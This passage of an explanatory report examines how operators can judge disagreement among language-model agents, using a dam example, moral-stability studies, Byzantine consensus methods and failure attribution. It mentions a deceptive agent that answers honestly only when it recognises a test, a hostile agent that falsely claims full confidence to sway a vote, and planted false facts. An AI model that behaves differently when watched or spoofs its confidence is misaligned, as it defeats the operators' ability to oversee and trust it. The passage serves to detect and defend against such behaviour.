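People disagreed more about the comments that divided the agents, so the agents' decisions partly indicate which cases people find contentious. The states also predicted high human disagreement slightly better than a simpler measure that used only how different the agents' reasons were. The states had an F1 score of 0.548, compared with 0.503 for the simpler measure and 0.401 for random flagging. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged comments that were contentious, with recall, the share of contentious comments that the method flagged.

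These scores are weak evidence about whether similar reasons reveal a value dispute. Random flagging had a precision of 0.333, so about 200 of the 600 comments were contentious. Flagging by the states caught 84.5% of them, or roughly 169. Only 76 comments showed convergent disagreement, so the method must also have flagged many comments on which the agents' reasons differed. Most of its success probably came from detecting that the agents had reached different decisions.

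The human ratings do not separate the two disagreement states well either, with means of 0.782 and 0.751. The figure for convergent agreement is a bigger problem for the default actions, because the system would decide those comments automatically even though people disagreed about them nearly as much as about the comments the agents disagreed on. That figure is uncertain because only 24 comments were in that state.

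In a larger follow-up with 1,000 comments, *Knowing When to Escalate* reports an F1 score of 0.59 for the four states and 0.51 for the simpler measure. The researchers set their thresholds on a separate sample, which makes this a fairer test. The agents counted as agreeing when at least four of the five gave the same decision. A classifier trained on 200 human-rated examples scored 0.56, so the four states did well for a method that needs no such training. The follow-up supports using the states to choose cases for human review, but not to explain why people disagreed.

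### Similar reasons do not prove different values

Two agents can give similar reasons and still disagree without having different values, as the dam example shows. C might write that heavy rain could overtop the dam, that a release would damage farmland, and that a 35% chance of rain does not justify the damage. D might give the same reasons but put the chance at 60% and conclude that the damage is justified. The software would probably rate the two texts as very similar, report convergent disagreement, and send the case to a human. But C and D have identical values, and a better forecast could settle their dispute.

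The opposite mistake is also possible. A might write mostly about the danger of overtopping and C mostly about the farmland. The software would then detect different reasons and request more context, although A and C have nearly the same credence and further forecasts are unlikely to lead them to agree.

Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that text similarity is a coarse measure of whether two arguments are equivalent. They also note that on a factual task, similar reasons with different conclusions would look like inconsistency. This makes the method hard to use on a case like the dam, where the operator doesn't yet know whether the dispute is factual. It suits content moderation better, but even there, agents may disagree about facts, such as whether a comment was a joke.

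The experiment also used prompts to give the agents different perspectives. A split between the free-expression agent and the harm agent shows that the decision depends on which perspective the prompt emphasises. Five agents without such prompts might split for other reasons.

An operator can still use the four states as a quick first screen when agents give only text. If the screen shows disagreement of either kind, the operator can ask each agent for a credence and a loss, then run the substitution test on them.

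### Are models' moral judgements stable enough to count as values?

The substitution test assumes that each agent has stable values to report. Suppose A puts the loss from release at 0.20 when the question mentions the dam first, and at 0.45 when it mentions the farmland first. At a shared credence of 0.375, A would favour release after the first wording and holding after the second. The operator might then mistake an effect of wording for a dispute about values.

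van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested how much such changes matter. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. Four models judged each post, and then judged edited versions that kept the same conflict. Some edits changed a trivial detail, while others retold the story from another point of view. In a smaller test on 100 of the original posts, the researchers left the story alone and moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, which holds a model's standing instructions. The table shows how often the verdict changed:

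| Model | Same question repeated | Trivial edits | New point of view | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.5% |

Trivial edits made no more difference than asking the same question again. The other changes mattered much more. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the question stayed the same, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved. An operator who only repeated the original question would have missed this. (Repeated questions are more useful for finding faults, which the next section covers.)

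A model can change its verdict even when its values are stable. A story is weaker evidence when told by the person who wants to be cleared than when told by an outsider, so a new point of view could reasonably change what the model believes happened. Moving the instructions adds nothing to the evidence, so it gives the model no such reason to change its verdict.

The instability was worst in ambiguous cases. When a model had originally found nobody at fault, edits changed 54.0% of its verdicts, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. This is a problem for a group of agents, because an operator is most likely to want several opinions on ambiguous cases.

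*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) reports a more alarming figure, with contradiction rates of up to 78%. The researchers gave three small open models four moral scenarios, with prompts that encouraged the models to reason from duties, outcomes or character. They wrote three versions of the prompt for each combination, translated the answers into formal logic, and looked for contradictions between pairs of answers.

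The 78% refers to seven of nine pairs, all from duty-based prompts about lying to a mother with dementia. Across the whole experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) contained a contradiction, and two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and moral approach had none. Some of the contradictions are debatable. In one, a model wrote that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, and elsewhere that it depended on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would probably call this a change of emphasis. The prompts were also not fully equivalent, since one asked whether lying was morally correct and another asked about telling the truth.

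Newer models look more consistent in the clinical study. Chandak and colleagues gave each model each case ten times, and a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine of the ten times in at least 82% of the cases. The physicians were much more divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them agreed on a recommendation. However, the models' results show only that they gave consistent answers to the same question, as GPT-4.1 did on the Reddit posts.

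Training can make a model steadier in one way and less steady in another. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that it scored itself. On ambiguous moral choices, reversing the order of the options then changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%. But the trained model accepted the user's framing of a situation in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. This increase is small, but it shows why one kind of check is not enough. Another check is to ask whether someone should not do something instead of whether they should, since *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that this change could alter models' moral stances.

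Other agents' answers can have the same effect as a change of wording. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discuss 1,000 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, chosen because human commenters disagreed about them. The models either answered at the same time and then read one another's answers, or took turns, so that later speakers had read the earlier verdicts before giving their own.

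A model that rarely revises its verdicts may not have firm values. When models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 3.1% of dilemmas with Claude and 0.6% with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini revised theirs in 28% to 41%. When the models took turns, however, each earlier verdict in the round multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same verdict by 8.68, compared with 5.21 for Gemini and 1.05 for Claude. GPT-4.1 and Claude agreed within one round almost 90% of the time if Claude answered first, 66.1% if they answered separately, and 40% if GPT-4.1 answered first.

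The values the models mentioned also changed during the discussion. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model list up to five values in each explanation, and measured the overlap between the lists. In discussions between two models that began with disagreement, the overlap rose by 30% to 60% when the models reached consensus, but by only 6% to 17% when they never agreed. The experiment does not show whether the models persuaded each other about what mattered or changed their verdicts first and then wrote reasons to fit.

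The researchers ran each of these experiments once, on models they describe as already outdated, and the effects may well differ in size in current models. Even so, the results give the operator good reason to ask about values before any discussion and in more than one way. The operator could ask each agent for its loss from release with the options in both orders, the instructions in different places, and the question phrased both as "should" and as "should not".

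Suppose A's answers then range from 0.15 to 0.25 and C's from 0.38 to 0.45. At a shared credence of 0.375, A always releases and C always holds, so their value dispute persists across wordings. If C's answers ranged from 0.30 to 0.45, its advice would depend on the wording, and the operator should not treat any single answer as a measure of C's values.

### Agreement that more information would dissolve

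Agents can also agree because none of them knows enough to see that they want different things. Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025), in *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, study this in a computer simulation of people with conflicting interests. Six agents in two groups of three choose among three options: each group's favourite, which the other group likes least, and a compromise.

The agents start without knowing their own preferences and learn them from 90 arguments, 30 for each option. Each agent begins with 15 arguments picked at random. It scores an option by adding up the weights of the arguments it has heard for that option. The same argument can have more weight in one group than in the other, and d sets the size of the difference. An agent that had heard all 90 arguments would score its group's favourite at 1 + d, the compromise at 1, and the other group's favourite at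 1 − d, so fully informed groups always disagree.

In each round, one agent passes an argument to another. "Advocates" usually argue for whatever they currently prefer. An advocate with scores q for the options argues for option o with probability

exp(2q_o) / Σ exp(2q).

For example, scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 give probabilities of 47%, 32% and 21%. "Diplomats" use the same formula but leave out the option that their listener likes least. If that option is the diplomat's own favourite, the diplomat argues for the compromise 60% of the time. The discussion ends when all six agents prefer the same option, or when no further argument could make them agree.

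Stein and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination and counted how often the group reached a consensus:

| Type of agent | Small difference in interests (d = 0.2) | Large difference in interests (d = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When interests differ only slightly, an agent with 15 random arguments can easily misjudge what it wants. If several agents happen to start with the same preference, advocates repeat the arguments for it until the other agents adopt it. Diplomats cannot spread an early majority's preference this way, because they stop arguing for an option whenever the listener ranks it last. When interests differ greatly, most agents know roughly what they want from the start. Advocates then reinforce their own group's view, while diplomats spread arguments for the compromise, sometimes until every agent believes that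 the compromise is best for it.

The simulation cannot show how often this happens among AI agents, because its rules guarantee that full information will divide the group. It does show that politeness and advocacy can each produce a false consensus, depending on what the agents know at the start. Wan and colleagues found that language models can lose facts during a discussion, which creates a related risk.

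Suppose agents A to D at the dam all start from the same early forecast, which puts the chance of heavy rain at 0.50, and all favour release. A new radar image then lowers the chance to 0.30, and B, C and D switch to hold while A does not. The agents' values are unchanged, but their credence is now in the range where A's values lead to different advice from the others'.

The operator can check for this in advance by repeating the substitution test with every credence that tonight's forecasts could produce. These four agents all favor release as long as the chance of rain stays above 0.40. Stein and colleagues accept that an ill-informed consensus is not always worse than an honest disagreement, because a prompt decision may matter more in an emergency. The operator could reasonably act on the consensus tonight, but should not use it as a standing rule for the next storm.

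## Telling an uncertain agent from a malfunctioning one

The dam operator does not yet know that E's rain feed has stopped. The operator sees four credences between 0.25 and 0.60 and one of 0.02. E could be broken, honestly mistaken, or the only agent with good data. E's vote doesn't help the operator tell which, because E votes to hold along with B and C. An operator who looked for dissenting votes would suspect A and D instead. The operator would do better to compare the numbers that a fault could have distorted, which here are the credences.

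### How much dissent proves

Bayes' rule gives the chance that an agent is malfunctioning once we know that it dissents. Suppose 5% of agents are malfunctioning at any time, and a malfunctioning agent dissents on 80% of questions. Healthy agents dissent on 20% of hard questions but on only 1% of easy ones. Out of 1,000 agents:

| | Hard question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctioning agents that dissent | 50 × 0.80 = 40 | 50 × 0.80 = 40 |
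| Healthy agents that dissent | 950 × 0.20 = 190 | 950 × 0.01 = 9.5 |
| Chance that a dissenter is malfunctioning | 40 / 230 = 17% | 40 / 49.5 = 81% |

On a hard question, a dissenter is probably healthy. The chance that a dissenter is malfunctioning also depends on the share of all agents that are malfunctioning, assumed here to be 5%. An operator with no record of past faults has to guess that share. If it is only 1%, the chance falls to 4% on a hard question and 45% on an easy one.

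The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a malfunctioning agent produces the evidence than a healthy one. Here the evidence is dissent, and the odds of malfunction start at 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. On a hard question, a malfunctioning agent dissents 80% of the time and a healthy one 20%, so the ratio is 4. Dissent therefore raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of 17%. On an easy question the ratio is 80, so dissent raises the odds to 80 to 19, a probability of 81%.

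Whether it will rain tonight is a hard question, so E's forecast of 0.02 alone is weak evidence of a fault. The operator can learn more by asking the agents an easy question that depends on the same data, such as how much rain fell in the past hour. If four agents answer 6 mm and E answers 0 mm, a fault is much more likely.

An agent that agrees with the others may also be malfunctioning. With these figures, the chance of this is 1.3% on a hard question. Before any of the five agents at the dam has answered, there is a 23% chance that at least one is malfunctioning, if their faults are independent.

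The ratio can be multiplied again for each dissent only if a healthy agent's dissents are unrelated to one another. In that case, three dissents on hard questions would give 4³ = 64 and raise the chance of malfunction to 77%. But Agent A may vote for release in storm after storm while the others vote to hold, because it gives less weight to the loss of farmland than they do. A healthy agent with unusual values would produce a long run of such votes, and the substitution test would show this.

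### Replaying the inputs

If the operator saved each agent's data, the easiest test is to give each agent the other's data. If A gives a credence of 0.03 when it reads E's data, and E gives 0.31 when it reads A's, then E reasons much as A does and the problem is in E's data. The operator could confirm this by checking the time of E's latest reading, because data that ended at noon cannot show a storm that formed at six. If E still answered 0.02 with A's data, the operator would have to examine E itself.

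Giving E its own data again would not have helped, because E would have returned 0.02 again. A replay can also miss an intermittent fault, such as a request to a weather service that fails the first time and works the second. If an agent keeps a memory between tasks, the operator has to restore that memory to its original state, or the replay tests a slightly different agent. If every agent reads the same faulty feed, swapping their data changes nothing.

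### Repeating and rewording the question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can answer the same question differently each time. The operator can ask each agent several times in fresh sessions and compare two kinds of spread: how much one agent's answers vary, and how much the agents differ from one another. Suppose four of the agents give these credences:

| Agent | Five answers to the same question | Average | Standard deviation |
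|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25, 0.05, 0.60, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.33, 0.35, 0.36, 0.34, 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.57, 0.60, 0.62, 0.58, 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

C and D really disagree. The gap between their averages is about ten times the larger of their standard deviations, so asking them again will not close it. B's first answer of 0.25 looked unremarkable beside the others, but it was close to a random draw. B may be unable to judge the question, or it may be malfunctioning.

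For answers in words, one measure of spread is semantic entropy. The operator collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose an agent says ten times when heavy rain will arrive. Five answers mean before midnight, three mean after midnight, and two mean not tonight. H is then 1.49 bits. If all ten mean before midnight, H is 0, even if no two use the same words.

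High entropy shows that an agent has no settled answer, but not why. If all five agents have high entropy on a question, the question is probably hard. If only B does, B is worth checking for a malfunction.

Rewording a question can expose other faults. An agent that puts the probability of heavy rain at 0.30 should put the probability of no heavy rain at 0.70, and its answer should not depend on whether the question uses inches or millimetres. An agent that works properly may still fail some rewordings, as models did when they changed their moral verdicts because the question was written from a different point of view.

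E passes all of these tests. It answers 0.02 every time, gives 0.98 to the opposite claim, and has the smallest spread of the four, so an operator who treated consistency as a sign of health would trust E most. Repeating a question exposes unstable answers but misses errors that stay the same, such as those caused by a frozen feed or by a misconception the model learned in training.

### Questions with known answers

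The operator can also mix in questions whose answers are already known. Suppose a healthy agent gets each of ten such questions right with probability 0.95, and a malfunctioning one with probability 0.60. If an agent scores six out of ten, the likelihood ratio is

(0.60/0.95)⁶ × (0.40/0.05)⁴ = 260.

After the agent dissented on a hard question, the chance that it was malfunctioning was 17%. Its score on the ten questions raises that chance to 98%. A perfect score would have cut it to 0.2%. The last two figures assume that the agent's mistakes on the ten questions are independent, so ten versions of one question would give much weaker evidence.

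The questions also have to test the part of the agent that may have failed. If the operator gives E the readings from ten past storms and asks whether heavy rain followed, E could score ten out of ten even with a broken feed, because the operator has supplied the data. A useful test requires E to fetch a current reading that the operator can check independently. A deceptive agent may recognise a test and answer honestly only then, so test questions should look like ordinary work.

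Values have no known answers of this kind, but some of the developers' intentions are clear enough to test. If the developers meant the agent to put human life above lost water, the operator can ask it whether to make a release that would flood an occupied campsite. An agent that recommends the release to save a little water fails the test, even if its forecasts are excellent. Putting the loss from release at 0.20 instead of 0.40 is not a failure unless the developers specified a narrower range.

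### Calibration over many cases

An agent is calibrated if its credences match how often things happen. On nights when it gives heavy rain a credence of 0.30, heavy rain should fall about 30% of the time. A single night is almost no evidence of whether the agent is calibrated, but over 100 such nights the expected number with heavy rain is 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6. Heavy rain on 36 nights would be unremarkable, but 50 would show that something is wrong.

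This test is slow. Suppose the frozen feed keeps E at 0.02 for a month in which heavy rain falls on three of 30 nights. If 0.02 were the right probability, three or more such nights would occur only about 2% of the time. The operator would then have good reason to suspect E, but weeks too late for tonight's decision. An excellent record from last year would not help either if the feed failed this morning.

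An agent can be calibrated and still be broken. If heavy rain falls on 10% of nights and the frozen feed had left E's credence at 0.10, that credence would match the long-run frequency exactly, but E could no longer tell a stormy night from a clear one. The operator should therefore also check whether E's credence rises before storms. The operator can also use records like these to set an agent's influence. For example, *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives more voting weight to models with better answers and higher trust scores.

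### How annotation researchers separate error from variation

Researchers who pay people to label text face a similar problem, because annotators disagree and some of their labels are mistakes. One approach estimates how hard each item is and how able each annotator is at the same time. In a standard form from educational testing, the Rasch model, an annotator of ability θ labels an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

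1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

An annotator with an ability of 3 makes errors on 20% of items with a difficulty of 1.6 and on 1% of items with a difficulty of −1.6. If dissent means error, these are the rates of healthy dissent in the calculation above, and an operator with enough past cases could estimate them with this kind of model instead of guessing.

The Rasch model assumes that each item has one correct label. If the researchers don't know that label, they have to infer it from the annotators' answers, so an annotator who reads ambiguous sentences in an unusual but defensible way will seem to have low ability. An agent with unusual values would get a low score for the same reason.

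In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) designed a way to tell reasoned disagreement from error. Their annotators read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Suppose the first sentence is "A woman is carrying an umbrella" and the second is "It is raining". One annotator may choose "implied", because people usually carry umbrellas in the rain, and another "neither", because the woman may be expecting rain later. Both have a reason, but an annotator who chose "contradicted" after misreading "carrying" as "closing" would have made an error.

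In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label, producing 1,933 explanations. In the second, each annotator judged whether every label and explanation was valid, including their own, making 7,732 judgements in total. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which uses the data to test a statistical model of labelling, adds that the second round was two months later and that the annotators did not know who had written what. A label that its author rejects after two months is probably a slip. If the author and others still accept the explanation, the disagreement is more likely to be legitimate. The second round also allows us to compare how much the annotators differ with how consistent each one is, as in the table for B to E.

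Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors without a second round. GPT-4 did best but still did worse than people. That result is more than two years old, so later models may do better.

The dam's operator can copy this design. After saving the first answers, the operator removes the agents' names and shows all five explanations to each agent in a fresh session. This takes minutes instead of two months. Suppose D's explanation confuses a 60% chance of light rain with a 60% chance of heavy rain. D may reject its own explanation on a second reading, and the operator can then ask for a new credence. If D and two others accept the explanation, the operator should treat D's high figure as a real difference in world models.

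E would probably accept its own explanation again, because its data still show no rain. The design catches one-time mistakes but not a persistent fault, which affects both rounds. The other agents could catch such a fault if E's explanation included the time of its last reading, so the operator should require agents to cite their data in their explanations.

### Byzantine agreement and its assumptions

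In the Byzantine generals problem, a group of n members that includes f traitors can reach agreement only if n is at least 3f + 1, unless the messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. Without such signatures, the group needs at least four members to tolerate one traitor and seven to tolerate two.

Three members are too few to reach agreement reliably if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose general A sends an order to B and C, who then tell each other what they received. B hears "attack" from A, but C reports that A said "retreat". Either A sent different orders or C is lying, and B cannot tell which.

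With a fourth member, D, the loyal members can follow the majority of the reports they receive. If A is loyal and orders everyone to attack, but D falsely reports "retreat", B has "attack" from A and C and "retreat" from D, so B attacks. If A is the traitor and sends "attack" to B and C but "retreat" to D, the three exchange what they received and each ends up with two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so they all attack.

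The five agents at the dam meet the bound for one traitor. However, the theorem only guarantees that the loyal members adopt the same plan, and that plan may be bad. For example, if the loyal commander has misread the map, the loyal members all attack the wrong hill.

Engineers use this result to run copies of a program on several computers. Healthy copies start in the same state, process the same commands in the same order and return the same output. If three computers return 417 and a fourth returns 392, the fourth has failed. In the Bayes calculation, healthy computers dissent on 0% of questions, so the chance that a dissenter is malfunctioning is 100%.

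Language models do not meet that condition. A, B, C and D are all healthy but give four different credences, and one model can give two answers to the same prompt. If the operator accepted only a credence that several agents reported exactly, it could accept none of tonight's five reports, and every agent would look faulty to every other. Healthy models may also fail to agree when no traitor is present, as in Berdoz and colleagues' number game. Systems that apply Byzantine methods to language models therefore need another way to decide which messages to trust.

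### Who judges an answer's reliability

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CP-WBFT, a method based on the agents' confidence. Each agent first adopts the answer of any neighbour more confident than itself. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

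The researchers measure confidence in two ways. The simpler way is to ask each agent for a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. The other way is to average the internal activations of one of the model's layers over the whole answer, compress them from about 4,096 numbers to 256, and pass them to a small classifier. They train the classifier on answers they know to be right or wrong, so it can estimate reliability without the agent's own rating. This second method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models usually do not give.

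Zheng and colleagues tested networks of seven agents, six of which they counted as malicious. When all seven could communicate, the activation method raised the agents' average accuracy from 14% to 100%, both in school mathematics and in judging whether requests were safe. With self-reported confidence, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% in mathematics, but only from 26% to 30% in safety. Each test had ten questions, which the researchers chose because strong models did well on them and weak models did badly.

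Groups of language models often tolerated more traitors than the classical limit allows, but this does not contradict the theorem, which covers agents that do anything at all, including the worst possible thing. In the mathematics test with self-reported confidence, the average agent was right 70% of the time before any exchange. Even if the one honest agent was always right, the six "malicious" ones must have been right at least 65% of the time on average, which makes them more like weaker colleagues than saboteurs.

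Relying on self-reported confidence can let one wrong agent override several correct ones. Suppose four agents answer a question correctly with confidences between 0.7 and 0.9, and a fifth answers wrongly with a confidence of 1.0. Under CP-WBFT, all four adopt the wrong answer. The fifth agent could be reporting 1.0 sincerely, because its frozen data look perfectly clear.

In Self-Anchored Consensus, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, the receiver judges the message. The agents repeat four steps for several rounds:

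1. Each agent sends its answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores its own answer and every answer it has received from 0 to 1, ignoring any confidence that the senders report.
3. It takes the neighbours that scored below its own answer and discards the lowest F of them, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours it must withstand.
4. It revises its answer using those that remain, and gives more attention to the higher scores.

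Suppose an agent scores its own answer at 0.7 and its neighbours' at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 3, it discards the three lowest scores and keeps the 0.6, even though it is below 0.7.

The network must have enough links to carry information despite this filtering, so Lee and colleagues require it to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside that group. An (F + 1)-robust network is still 1-robust after every agent ignores up to F neighbours, so information can spread through all of it. Seven fully connected agents allow F = 3, and five allow F = 2. Scoring requires many model calls, n(1 + 2T) for n agents and T rounds. Seven agents and six rounds need 91, compared with seven for a plain vote.

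Lee and colleagues compared the two methods in groups of seven, with four strong agents, two weaker honest ones and one hostile one. The hostile agent sent answers from a weak model and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. These are the results when every agent could communicate with every other:

| Test | Method | Average agent before | Average agent after | Majority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
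| 100 mathematics problems | CP-WBFT | 52.7% | 42.3% | 43.0% |
| | Self-Anchored Consensus | 53.7% | 54.1% | 80.0% |
| 30 common-sense questions | CP-WBFT | 69.0% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| | Self-Anchored Consensus | 69.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% |
| 500 mathematics problems, smaller models | CP-WBFT | 56.6% | 45.5% | 47.2% |
| | Self-Anchored Consensus | 55.7% | 62.1% | 74.4% |

With only 30 questions, a score of 83.3% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The gap between 16.7% and 83.3% is far larger than that, but the differences between network layouts are not. Self-Anchored Consensus scored 73.3% on one layout and 83.3% on another, a difference of three questions. The run with 500 problems found an effect in the same direction, which makes the main result more credible. But the only attack the researchers tried was the hostile agent's false confidence, which directly targets the number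 that this form of CP-WBFT relies on. The result provides little evidence about the version that reads activations, which an agent cannot fool just by claiming to be certain.

A further test used four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and three hostile agents on competition mathematics. After six rounds, the majority was right on 93.3% of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus and on 10.0% with CP-WBFT. The filter limited much of the damage from the exchange, but the group did not need to exchange answers at all. All four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had answered every problem correctly at the start, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four to three.

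Lee and colleagues also count honest errors as Byzantine, so by their definition three of the seven agents were Byzantine, which is more than the classical limit allows. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) classes an agent that hallucinates as honest if it follows the protocol and its answers are no worse than expected from a language model. By that definition, only one of the seven was Byzantine. Readers therefore need to know which definition is being used to interpret a claim that a system tolerates a given number of Byzantine agents.

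The two weaker agents were also worth keeping, though an operator might have expelled them as faulty. In the run with 500 problems, their accuracy rose from 42% to 55% as they read better answers. Keeping the hostile agent would have brought no benefit.

In Jo's own system, separate agents act as judges and each scores an answer on five criteria. The system combines their scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores, which limits the influence of a dishonest minority. When each agent reports a single number, the geometric median is the ordinary median, which is 0.30 for the five credences at the dam. If E had reported 0.29 or 0, the median would still be 0.30, but the average would change. The method stops working once most of the judges are dishonest or share a fault.

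Self-Anchored Consensus has a similar limit, because the receiver may be the faulty agent. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident faulty agent can give correct answers low scores and so keep its error. E would do this if it judged the others' forecasts against its own data. The filter is also unsuitable for disputes about values. If C scored A's advice, it might mark A down for caring too little about the farmland and discard the advice as an error, even though A is working properly.

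### When the majority is broken

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 of XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France as flight 888T. The crew were to check its systems before the airline returned it to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three sensors measured the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The flight computers use the sensors' readings to prevent this.

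Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at about 32,000 feet. According to *Information Sheet I* from the BEA, the French agency that investigated the accident, sensors 1 and 2 stayed in the same positions until the end of the flight. Albright (2016), who quotes the BEA's findings in a case study for pilots, gives their readings as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, both normal for cruising. The monitoring system did not warn the crew because the two sensors had frozen at almost the same time and angle.

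Later the crew slowed down to check that the computers would prevent a stall. The pilots expected the protection to activate, but it never did, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The speed had fallen to 99 knots when sensor 3, which was still working, set off the stall warning. The pilots lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 62 seconds after the warning, killing all seven people on board.

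The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The crew also improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, although Airbus's manual called for 14,000, and nobody reset the tail surface that was pushing the nose up. But the protection failed because two sensors with the same fault in effect outvoted the working one. Pen Test Partners, a security company, describes such voting directly in an incident with another Airbus, an A321. Its computers compared three sensors to find a faulty one. When two stuck at the same reading, the computers discarded the only valid value. EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes what appears to be the same incident in its *Navigation* notice on replacing such sensors. The computers wrongly activated the stall protection, but the crew regained control and landed safely.

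Voting among sensors is much less safe when they share a cause of failure. Suppose each of three sensors fails independently on one flight in 1,000. If sensors 1 and 2 agree and sensor 3 differs, sensor 3 is about 1,000 times more likely to have failed alone than the other two are to have failed together. Now suppose that careless washing also freezes sensors 1 and 2 together on one flight in 2,000. When sensor 3 differs, the majority is now wrong about one time in three. The three readings are the same in both cases, so comparing them can't reveal the difference.

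A different kind of evidence revealed the fault. The aircraft estimated its weight from the angle of attack, and also from its take-off weight and the fuel it had burned. The second estimate did not depend on the angle-of-attack sensors, so it provided a known answer against which to check the first. When the two no longer matched, the cockpit computer displayed a message telling the crew to check the weight, but they did not notice it.

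At the dam, A, B, C and D could share a frozen weather feed while E had the only working one. E's credence would still be the outlier, but the operator would be wrong to discard it. A gauge reading of how fast the river is rising would be better evidence than another vote, because the gauge does not depend on any weather feed.

### Tracing a failure to one agent

After a failure, the operator can search the logs for the agent responsible, which researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of language-model agents. For each failure, annotators marked the responsible agent and the step at which it made the decisive error. The dataset is used to test whether software can identify both.

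The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5% of the time. The best accuracy for finding the exact step was only 14.2%, and some methods did worse than random guessing. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, among the strongest reasoning models at the time, were also too unreliable for practical use. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't show what is possible now.

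The two scores differ so much partly because naming the right agent is easier than naming the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. An agent may act ten times in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) adds a score that also accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one. An approximate location is often enough for a person who will read that part of the log anyway.

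Newer tests are larger and closer to real use. *StepFinder* (2026) reports 184 failures in the official Who&When test sets, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 1,750 failures from a successor, Who&When Pro, and 219 from the dataset of *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. It excludes Who&When Pro's single-agent failures because attribution is already nearly perfect for them. The remaining difficulty is following an error as it passes between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) normally withholds the task's correct answer from the method it tests, since an operator investigating a real failure often doesn't have it.

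All these scores rely on annotators having found the true culprit. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions this, because people with different ideas of how the task should have gone can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure. Its dataset keeps several annotators' judgements and their reasons instead of one official answer. The crash of flight 888T would be hard to label with one culprit, since the washing, the frozen sensors, the low altitude and the tail setting all contributed.

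Attribution also starts from failed tasks, so it can miss a malfunctioning agent whose group succeeds. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, planted a false fact in one of three agents that wrote code together, such as the wrong name for the Python function that removes duplicates. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the group's success rate was 71.5% without the false fact and between 71.0% and 71.7% with it, depending on how they planted it. The groups more often found solutions that avoided the disputed function, but performance collapsed when the researchers planted too many false facts. A good result is therefore poor evidence that every agent is working properly, and the operator should run the other tests even when tasks succeed.

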